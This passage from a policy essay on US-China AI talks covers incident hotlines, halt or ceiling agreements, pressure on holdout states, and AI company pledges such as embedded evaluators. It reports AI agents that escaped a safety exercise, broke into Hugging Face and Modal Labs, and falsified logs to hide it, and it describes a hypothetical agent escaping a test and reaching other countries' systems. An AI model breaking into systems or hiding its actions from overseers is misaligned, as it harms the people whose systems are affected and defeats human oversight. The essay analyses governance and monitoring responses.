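The two governments had promised another session of the dialogue in November, but it is not clear whether they held it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that they had confirmed the date as 27 November and that their teams had already discussed the agenda and participants several times. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. News coverage up to 5 December mentions neither a meeting on the 27th nor a postponement.

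By contrast, a working group on agriculture under the two countries' new trade board met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. An AI session might be more confidential, or might have been delayed by a few weeks because Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December. But a dialogue meant to build confidence builds less of it when outsiders cannot tell whether the meetings are happening.

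### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build. It most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, although a warning about AI would usually have to come first from a private company.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA what the two governments would need in order to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Each would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report such incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold above which one must notify the other. Finally, each would need technical staff to run the system, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator.

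If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from an American company's test and broke into computers in China, the company would have to notice and tell a government office. Staff there would judge whether the event passed the threshold and send their Chinese counterparts enough detail to find the agent and shut it out. The Chinese staff would have to trust the warning and know whom to call at the network under attack. If the agent reached a system that controls nuclear weapons, officials would need to alert both presidents quickly, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA.

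The United States still has no federal requirement that AI developers report safety incidents to the government. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but a state official is not the obvious choice to share them with the Chinese government. China would have to choose which of several ministries receives the reports.

The threshold is harder to settle, because people who want the channel have different events in mind. A Reuters report that VOA cites gives a useful test case. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Three possible thresholds would treat that event, and a more serious one, as follows:

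| Possible threshold | Agents break into Hugging Face | An AI-driven attack shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to computers in either country (Triolo's example) | Report | Report |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan of Brookings) | Probably no report | Report |
| A threat to national security (the September proposal, as Lim and Kok describe it) | Unclear | Unclear |

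A high threshold for notifications keeps the channel for emergencies and reveals little about either country's labs. It would also exclude near misses, which are where most of the learning is. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a Chinese state-media account, makes this argument. Without notifications, there is no growing record of cases from which to see how the risks are changing. A low threshold would supply that record, but each government would regularly have to tell a rival which of its systems had failed and how.

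According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each country to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This would work unevenly because OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on servers they control, so they can often see misuse. A Chinese developer that has published a model's weights cannot see what someone in a third country does with the model. China might therefore send fewer warnings than the United States even if it hid nothing, and American officials could easily mistake the difference for bad faith.

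There is also no obvious penalty if one government fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian says the arrangement should specify what happens then, but does not suggest a consequence. The other government could respond by withholding its own warnings, but that would leave both less safe. The channel would therefore depend mostly on each government expecting to need the other's warnings later. Triolo thinks it could stay useful even in tense periods if the two governments found a way to protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

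The channel would help a restriction on frontier AI most by clearing up mistakes. From the outside, an out-of-control agent might look much like a secret programme, which could be grounds for an attack under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Officials who already knew each other and had handled smaller incidents together would have a better chance of explaining the difference in time to prevent one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first serious emergency.

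### Washington

Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. During the September summit, after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules, he said that the United States would not slow down or give up its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the APEC summit in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". The same week, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

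These remarks are compatible if he means rules that each country makes for itself. His objection to "globalist" regulation would then apply strongly to the joint council and foreign inspectors in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and less to Plan A, which has no global regulator. But Plan A also caps capability, and his remark about "anything to control or stifle" would seem to rule that out.

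Bessent gave the administration's main argument for staying ahead when he told CNBC that the labs' "substantial lead" is America's best protection against foreign AI and that there is "no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was thinking of cyberattacks that use Chinese models. He has a point when a hacker is using a model already in circulation, because a stronger model helps the defender. The argument is weaker against a joint halt, because American companies could keep using their existing models for defence, and Chinese companies would not be producing better ones for attackers to use. The American lead would remain unless someone who cheated or stayed out of the halt caught up. Bessent's argument is therefore a reason to reject a unilateral pause or an agreement that nobody can verify.

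Officials in the administration take different positions on China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and was open to bargaining, but would insist on a favourable balance of power in Asia (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have differed over chip restrictions. Bloomberg reports, in the story Mint carried, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote November's Commerce Department rule on rented chips.

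Bessent therefore leads the talks on AI safety while his department shapes the chip controls that Beijing most wants to change. If Washington ever decided to trade chips for inspections, it would help that one official could negotiate both. But the arrangement also makes the dialogue fragile, because the dialogue depends heavily on him and is part of trade talks that could break down over tariffs.

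Some members of Congress want to go much further than the administration. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wrote in November that lawmakers' top priority should be to rein in the frontier labs, urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027." She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of the technology.

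Ansari's statement, as VOA quotes it, does not mention China. An American law that did what she asks would be a unilateral pause, and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects any moratorium because he fears losing the lead. A proposal to stop only if China also stopped would answer much of his objection and give Ansari most of what she wants. Trump would still have to negotiate it, because Congress cannot.

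### Beijing

Chinese politics are harder to observe, because officials rarely disagree in public. Their published statements nearly always pair risk with development. The Geneva account mentions support for technology that brings economic and social progress, Guo's statement in May puts development before governance, and in September he described the dialogue as a path towards "AI for good and for all". A government that presents AI as a benefit everyone should share can still accept safety rules, but would find it awkward to endorse a long halt.

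China still objects to American restrictions, as it did in Geneva in 2024. On 12 November 2026, two days after Bessent's speech, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed talks to reduce risk and avoid miscalculation, but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting high-tech exports to China. The editorial called for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within bounds. It did not ask Washington to lift the controls before talking, which fits how Beijing has behaved all year.

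The article by Yuyuan Tantian gives more detail on what Chinese officials wanted from the November session. It cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on concrete questions next. These included how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, and what to report, how quickly, and with what consequences for failing to do so. The article treats models that escape human control as a practical problem that both governments need to hear about at once. This is slight evidence against Kokotajlo's guess that China's leaders do not take loss of control very seriously. However, Yuyuan Tantian speaks to the public for the state, and an official can want to hear about accidents without believing that the technology could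 end in catastrophe.

The article also calls for a wider framework for AI in which more countries have a voice. On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In public, Beijing does not present itself as one of two leaders who would write the rules for everyone else. It might still accept that role in practice, as the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

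### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees some value in dialogue as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

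Events since September mostly support him. The presidents have added one spoken promise, and it is unclear whether the next session of the dialogue has happened. Talks between the two militaries suggest how slowly even modest agreements move. American and Chinese officers have met for years to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, and did so again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. After Xi's visit, Beijing revealed that the two countries were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow, amid differing views within the American administration. Collisions at sea are a familiar danger that both navies want to avoid. If a memorandum on that is hard to finish, an agreement limiting the most valuable industry in both countries will be much harder.

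Other specialists expected little more from November but were more hopeful. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit" and wanted each government to work out what it could do within its own system. Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The talks have also sped up somewhat. After Geneva, official talks stopped for more than two years, but in 2026 the governments went from a first mention in May to a working dialogue in September, with a vice premier and a cabinet secretary in charge.

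The proposals for joint leadership begin with similar steps, but Scher and colleagues and Friedman would soon add advance notice of large projects to any hotline, and nobody has agreed to that. An unrestrained race can also continue for years after two rivals open a channel for accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range weapons nine years after they set up their hotline. If Kokotajlo is even roughly right about how soon AI will automate AI research, nine years would be far too long to wait.

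McGuire's limit could change because it depends on what China's leaders expect. If the new controls on rented chips convinced them that they would not catch up, they might find an agreement more attractive, but they might also retaliate. A serious accident could change minds in both governments. Liao expects deadly mistakes by military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

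Without such a shock, the two governments are most likely to get further through talks about testing models before release. Bessent has said he expects these talks, and Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Any shared limit on capability would need common tests to show when a model had reached it. If the two governments agreed on those tests for their own purposes, they would already have part of what a limit requires, without having promised to adopt one.

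## How smaller states would be brought in, and what happens to holdouts

Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped frontier AI development, they would have perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. In that time, Washington and Beijing would have to bring other countries in or hold them back.

Countries differ in what they could offer or obstruct. The main supplier states, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, make products that are essential for building advanced AI chips. Countries such as Britain, France, Canada and India have large numbers of AI chips, many of the researchers who know how to use them, or both. Most countries have few of either, but almost any country could host a hidden AI project.

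### Supplier states

Any one supplier state could disrupt the production of frontier chips, but none could equip a holdout by itself. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best machines to a country outside the agreement, that country would still need Taiwanese manufacturing skill, Korean memory, and Japanese chipmaking chemicals and equipment, so a single defecting supplier would do less damage than its market share suggests.

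The suppliers' obvious threat is to stop selling, but that has little force against two governments trying to halt frontier AI, because a shortage of new chips would help them. Under a halt, a supplier's leverage comes from refusing to admit inspectors or threatening to sell to outsiders. The threat to stop selling would have much more force under Plan A, where AI keeps advancing below a shared ceiling. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a summary of the plan, the world's compute would reach 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 300 times what the AI Futures Project expects at the start of 2029. A stoppage in Taiwan or the Netherlands would delay all of that growth.

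The suppliers would give up a good deal by joining the draft agreement. Members could sell AI chips to each other fairly freely, but every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues want this rule because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Under the rule, Washington could veto ASML's remaining sales to China, and Beijing could veto sales of the machines that TSMC needs. Washington and Beijing could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth.

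The Dutch, Korean and Japanese governments would have no vote on any of this unless they won seats on the council. They could reasonably demand seats, or at least an automatic right to sell to members in good standing, along with compensation for the sales their companies gave up.

Taiwan could not easily sign, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into TSMC's plants, perhaps with none from mainland China. But the draft's technical body would pass everything it learned to both leaders unfiltered, so Beijing would still receive the details.

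Taiwan would also formally remain an outsider. The draft includes a presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to outsiders, so TSMC would need an exemption to keep buying machines. Other countries care what happens to Taiwan partly because they depend on its chips. A halt would reduce that dependence, so Taiwan might also want security guarantees.

Astral Codex Ten expects little trouble from any of these countries, because it describes the chip companies and factories outside the United States and China as belonging to "client states kept on very short leashes" that the two powers could simply instruct. The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China has worked roughly this way, but the pressure came from the United States. All four supplier states rely on the United States for their security, so Washington would have to secure their cooperation and Beijing would have to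 believe that it had. Washington's control is also limited, since tighter restrictions on ASML's older machines still depend on the Dutch government.

### Countries with many chips or researchers

A country with enough chips can break a ban whatever the suppliers do. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes European Union plans for five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those chips are at least as fast as an H100, one site could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about two months.

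MIRI therefore calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It expects inducements to be the main way of bringing them in, because most of them depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that could not buy replacements would lose most of its leverage within that time and would do best to bargain early.

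Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, so it is a better measure of how many researchers might be persuaded to go home than of what other countries can do today.

Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with substantial economic and military resources, will join only if it serves their interests. Force is not a serious option against some of them. No government could credibly threaten to bomb a data centre in France, for example, because France has nuclear weapons. Such countries could refuse to join unless they get a council seat, and each new seat would add another veto.

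### What joining would offer

MIRI wants to attract members by letting them use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI, and by having richer members give lower-income countries technical help and share their costs. Each member would have to locate its own chips and help monitor countries outside the coalition. This work would take up a larger share of a small country's economy, and a small country may lack the intelligence agencies to do it. MIRI expects the founders to do much of it early on, when the most countries are still outside. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council also pay the coalition's regular budget, so the United States and China would pay all of it at first.

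Access to existing AI would give smaller states little reason to join. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that countries worried about their sovereignty find Chinese open models attractive because they can modify the models and run them on their own servers without signing a contract with an American provider. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it during a halt. The coalition would have more success offering the chips needed to run these models, since only members could buy new ones.

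As drafted, the agreement would still let people in outside countries rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors could see what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such rentals too. Allowing rentals gives an outside country less reason to join, but also less reason to build its own data centres, and the second effect probably matters more for safety.

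Plan A could offer more because its models would keep improving. Other countries would get access to them, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, though a much smaller one than Americans would get. Hamamoto reports that each American adult would receive $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere would receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000. The gap would grow from about 38 times to 111 times. The AI Futures Project calls this a concession to political reality and does not consider it fair. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta might still accept the widening gap, since the alternative could be nothing.

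Dennis and Manning, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They find that calls for it usually appeal to inclusive growth, to technological self-determination for poorer countries, or to geopolitical aims such as stronger partnerships. Shared clusters would serve growth and partnership but do little for self-determination, because someone else would own the machines and decide what could run on them.

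### How a holdout can undo an agreement

A holdout could cause serious trouble without building superintelligence. The easiest way would be to attract researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. If he is right, a country that hired 15 of them would have more than a tenth of the total. The draft tries to prevent this by barring members' citizens from doing or funding banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI also wants the coalition to pay former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away.

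Members could also use holdouts to cheat, by moving research to a country that inspectors do not visit. Because everyone would know this was possible, one holdout could weaken members' confidence in one another even if nobody was cheating.

A firm in a holdout country could sell newer AI without paying for inspections, and it would take business from firms inside the agreement. MIRI expects companies to lobby their governments against joining or staying in it. In undecided countries, cautious companies might oppose joining because they feared less cautious competitors in neighboring countries.

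A holdout could also keep improving its methods until it needed only a small number of chips. 1,000 H100-equivalents, too few for satellites to find reliably, would take about 16 years to match Grok 4's training run. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have in the past, then three years from now the same result would take only seven months of computing. But that pace comes from research worldwide. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a country with a tenth of them would need 30 years to make the same gains. MIRI also expects this to take a compute-poor country many years, though it warns that even a few researchers moving there could strengthen the country's programme disproportionately.

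The most dangerous holdout would be a country with its own chips that raced to build superintelligence. Members might try to sabotage the project, but if they were not sure sabotage would work, some might leave the agreement and join the race. The agreement could therefore collapse even if the holdout never came close to superintelligence.

### The ladder of pressure

Pressure on a holdout would start with a rule that members could not normally sell it AI chips or the machines to make them, even if it had done nothing suspicious. The draft would also require members to get permission before selling outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which covers most of the processors in phones and laptops. If the coalition used this power fully, staying out would affect ordinary consumers as well as AI companies.

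Trade measures would come next. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members and restricting the raw materials and other inputs that a holdout's AI industry needs. The import ban would also protect firms inside the agreement from being undercut. If these measures failed, members could impose wider economic sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council.

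The draft's last resort is disruption, which means sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. Disruption must be based on credible evidence, be necessary and proportionate, and come with a public explanation of its aims and the conditions for ending it. The draft forbids annexation and regime change. MIRI's *Summary* presents the earlier steps as a way to avert war, because a government that believed a rival was building superintelligence might otherwise attack at once.

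Denying countries advanced AI chips is likely to work better than denying them nuclear weapons did. MIRI cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can respond to a country that breaks the rules, but the commentary in the draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop the country's nuclear programme. North Korea could produce its own plutonium, whereas no country outside the chip supply chain is close to making advanced AI chips. Denial would do much less against a country that already has many chips, so the agreement would depend most on its harshest measures against the countries best able to resist them.

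The legal basis for those measures is thin. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack that has occurred, but the draft argues that AI may require action beforehand. Members would promise not to treat such action against one another as aggression, but a country that never joined could see the same strike as an act of war.

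### When the holdout is somebody's friend

The two leaders would probably cooperate well against a holdout that neither liked. But many holdouts would have one of the two as a patron. Israel, which is close to the United States, and Pakistan, which is close to China, both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India also stayed out, and the United States later persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for it.

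Under the draft, a leader that backs a holdout could block much of the collective response, because urgent inspections and council calls for sanctions both require consensus. The other leader could still deny the holdout chips, since either leader can veto a sale. It could also impose its own sanctions, but these would achieve little if the holdout kept trading with its backer. If it still considered the project dangerous, it would be left with taking further action alone, possibly by force.

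A veto would also look suspicious, because a friendly country that inspectors cannot enter is the natural place for a leader to hide its own AI development. If Beijing protected a partner's undeclared data centre, Washington would have to ask whether it was really China's, and Beijing would ask the same question if Washington protected an ally's.

Alliances make the military step especially dangerous. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies. If China attacked a data centre in Japan and claimed to have credible evidence, Washington would be expected to accept the attack under the AI agreement but to respond under its defence treaty. No American president could safely promise in advance to choose the AI agreement.

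The negotiators could reverse the voting rule, as the 2015 Iran deal did. Penalties would take effect after a formal complaint unless the United States and China both voted to stop them, so neither could use a veto to protect a friendly state. Either country might still refuse to enforce the penalties against such a state, as Russia and China did with Iran. But other states could lawfully enforce them, and the other leading country would have an option short of acting alone. To prevent abuse, the automatic penalties could be limited to chips and AI services.

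### What say other countries would have

The draft and Plan A both leave other countries with little formal power, but they differ in what else they provide:

| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote** | Only with a council seat, which both leaders must approve | Close to none, though larger countries can bargain |
| **Information** | Both leaders see everything, while others see what the council shares | Anyone can read how companies train frontier models |
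| **Building AI** | Small models freely, medium ones with approval from both leaders | New models up to the shared ceiling |
| **Main benefits** | Chips, shared clusters and help with costs | Access to better AI and a small share of the wealth |

Plan A offers smaller states a lesser formal role than the draft does, but probably more influence. The public could see when a rule was wrong, and Hamamoto reports that dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the frontier. A country with its own leading company has bargaining power even without a vote. Under the draft, Brazil could be invited to sit in on a debate, but it would have little leverage if the debate went badly.

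In Plan A, most of the world joins within the first year. Astral Codex Ten calls including these countries a "nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. That may be true of most countries, but it is a poor description of Taiwan or the Netherlands, and not a much better one of the European Union, with its half a million AI chips.

Giving other countries real votes could let them break ties between the United States and China, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether Washington or Beijing would accept that. With only two votes, neither can be outvoted, but a third voter could side with either one against the other. Adding seats in pairs, with one country close to each leader, might be easier to agree on, though it would mostly reproduce the deadlock of the two-vote arrangement.

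### The case against rule by two

Both designs would subject most of the world to rules it did not write. The two leading countries also did the most to create the danger. Other countries would give up a technology they had hardly begun to develop, and some could face attack under an agreement they had never signed. The same complaint of unfairness has weakened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades.

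Joining would not protect a country from later changes. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, but under the draft an amendment binds every member once the council approves it. The council can also revise the purposes of the main articles. The United States and China could therefore decide to build superintelligence together, and the members that had given up their own programmes would have no vote. They could leave, but only by surrendering their large chip clusters.

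Plan A would also spread the physical risks, because the leaders would put new data centres in Mongolia and Canada. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would try to seize the Chinese sites in Canada, and China would destroy those sites first. A conflict between their much larger neighbours would thus begin in Canada and Mongolia. The two countries could demand a lot in return for hosting the sites, and they ought to have a say in when anyone may strike.

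Defenders of joint leadership can reasonably reply that if superintelligence could kill everyone, a country that builds it puts everyone else at risk without their consent. A holdout's right to be left alone does not obviously outweigh other countries' right not to be endangered. Other countries also have little say at present. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes American AI governance as having "no treaty, no charter, and no vote", and the AI race affects people in Ghana as much as a halt would.

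That reply is enough to justify denying chips to a holdout, and perhaps imposing sanctions. It is a much weaker defence of letting two governments alone decide when force is justified, because they might act on poor evidence or for unrelated reasons. It also depends on how dangerous AI is. A country that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would think the two powers were protecting their own position, and the people telling it that its estimate was wrong would be the ones who wrote the rules.

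Two small changes would address part of the objection. The coalition could require a majority of all members to approve any amendment that loosened the limits, which would stop the leaders from jointly abandoning the halt. The leaders might accept this because they would keep their control over the ordinary rules. An independent panel could also publish its view of the evidence before a strike, unless the case was urgent. Neither change would give smaller states a veto over safety measures.

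### What smaller states propose for themselves

One response is to join the race to build frontier models. The Oxford blueprint, written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others from universities and institutes in many countries, uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have substantial talent and resources but too little scale. Without frontier models, it argues, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese systems or be weaker without them. A supplier could cut off a dependent country, copy its data or keep the best models for itself. Pooling compute, talent and data would let bridge powers build competitive models and become "rule-makers" instead of "rule-takers".

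Judging by the blueprint's numbers, this would be difficult. In its count of known clusters from October 2025, the other members of the G7 together had 79,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the American total and a third of China's. The count is far from complete, but the gap is large. The blueprint projects that a leading compute cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, roughly as much as all the European commitments it lists combined. The partnership would also need American chips, so Washington could stop it. Abecassis and colleagues reply that frontier results depend on how well developers use their resources, and that a project that fell short would still train researchers and support local companies.

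A successful partnership would complicate joint leadership by the United States and China. It would add a third developer at the frontier and give its members a much stronger claim to a council seat. A halt would ban the work those members had funded. Under Plan A they could continue the project below the ceiling, so bridge powers have good reason to prefer Plan A.

A second proposal would have smaller states start the restriction themselves. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls the alternative a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty. The proposed pact would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. Penalties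 would rise to complete economic isolation, with each step tied in advance to a particular breach. All members would act at once so that no country faced retaliation alone.

The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Without India, the pact would need many other populous countries. It would be strongest if the supplier states joined, because they could deny new chips to the United States and China as well as to small holdouts. In theory, each superpower would then want to join first to isolate the other, and the two would still end up leading jointly, but on terms that other states had written.

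The supplier states seem unlikely to take that risk while they depend on American protection. Timing is also a problem, as the proposal acknowledges, because a superpower might accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory once it believed superintelligence was within reach. The pact also allows members to treat the most dangerous research as an imminent armed attack, so it raises the same problem with the use of force as the MIRI draft, except that weaker countries would be making the threats.

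Governments have asked for less, and no group of them has adopted a plan like the middle-power pact. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, 88 countries and regions endorsed a declaration that put rapid adoption of AI ahead of strict safety rules. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and others into that year's G7 summit, where, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports, the discussions of AI, apart from child safety, centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The Asia Research Institute's commentary *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers in Europe, Asia, Canada and Australia must now build the safety frameworks that the superpowers have neglected.

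The United States and China are now competing for these countries' support. China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries against joining "duplicative initiatives", though the United States had not sent it when the article appeared. A small state can gain from this rivalry by accepting chips from one side and models from the other. Joint leadership would end this, so the coalition's inducements would have to be worth more than what the two countries now offer separately.

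## What companies would have to do, and what they have offered

Companies would have to carry out any restriction on frontier AI that Washington and Beijing wrote. Private companies own most of the models, data centres and chip designs involved, and an American president cannot simply order OpenAI or Google to stop training. Congress would have to pass a law, which the companies could challenge in court.

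The American government already has some power over AI companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend some of its models, and that OpenAI had to delay the rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures affect who can use a finished model. A restriction on frontier AI would also have to cover training and research, and no federal law requires companies to ask permission for either.

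### Duties under a halt and under a shared ceiling

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would let developers sell the models they already have but not build better ones. Plan A would let them keep training at monitored sites under a shared ceiling.

| | Halt | Shared ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **AI developers** | Serve existing models, get permission for mid-sized training runs, stop research on more capable general models | Train new models up to the ceiling, publish how they train them |
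| **Cloud providers** | Keep all but the smallest clusters at monitored sites, show that customers are not training large models | Keep chips at monitored sites, rent them out for permitted training |
| **Chipmakers** | Account for every chip, stop research on better AI chips, perhaps accept a cap on output | Sell only to licensed customers, admit auditors from both countries, keep expanding |

Cloud providers would have to reveal a great deal in either case, because modern training runs are small compared with the largest data centres. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. At full speed, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day, and Huawei's Horinger site in about two weeks. A provider that kept records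 only of jobs its customers labelled as training could easily miss a run of that size.

A halt would free most of the AI industry's research and training compute for paying customers, so a company with popular models might make more money for a year or two. Its share price would probably still fall, because investors are paying for models that do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Chipmakers would suffer most, since customers would need new chips mainly to replace old ones. Under Plan A, chipmakers would supply an enormous expansion, so Nvidia has far more reason to fight a halt than a ceiling.

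### What the employees asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. It paused its model training in response, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

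A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller American and British labs. The statement had 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

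Employees of frontier AI labs argue in an open letter that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools ..." to pace automated AI development.

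The signers want the ability to slow down but leave open whether anyone should use it. They do not name China or propose a limit. This probably helps explain why so many people signed, including executives who are still competing hard. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, so the statement is partly a company position, not just a staff protest. Still, the people who would lose most from a slowdown have publicly accepted the main premise of joint leadership, that restraint by one company or one country does not last.

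### Evaluators and the White House accord

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September, urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. Later that month Amodei made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

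Anthropic immediately committed to Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators. A team from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, would have continuing access much like an employee's. It would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would also take this step, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

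Embedded evaluators would help an agreement with China more than anything else the companies have offered, because research is the hardest thing to verify from outside. A company that already lets outsiders read its code and attend its meetings would find treaty inspectors less of a shock. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to show their methods to American evaluators, they will resist Chinese ones much more. Beijing would also have little reason to rely on reports from an evaluator that an American company had chosen.

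Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India reports that he expected research to continue while companies withheld new abilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse, but it would also hide each company's real progress from its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain.

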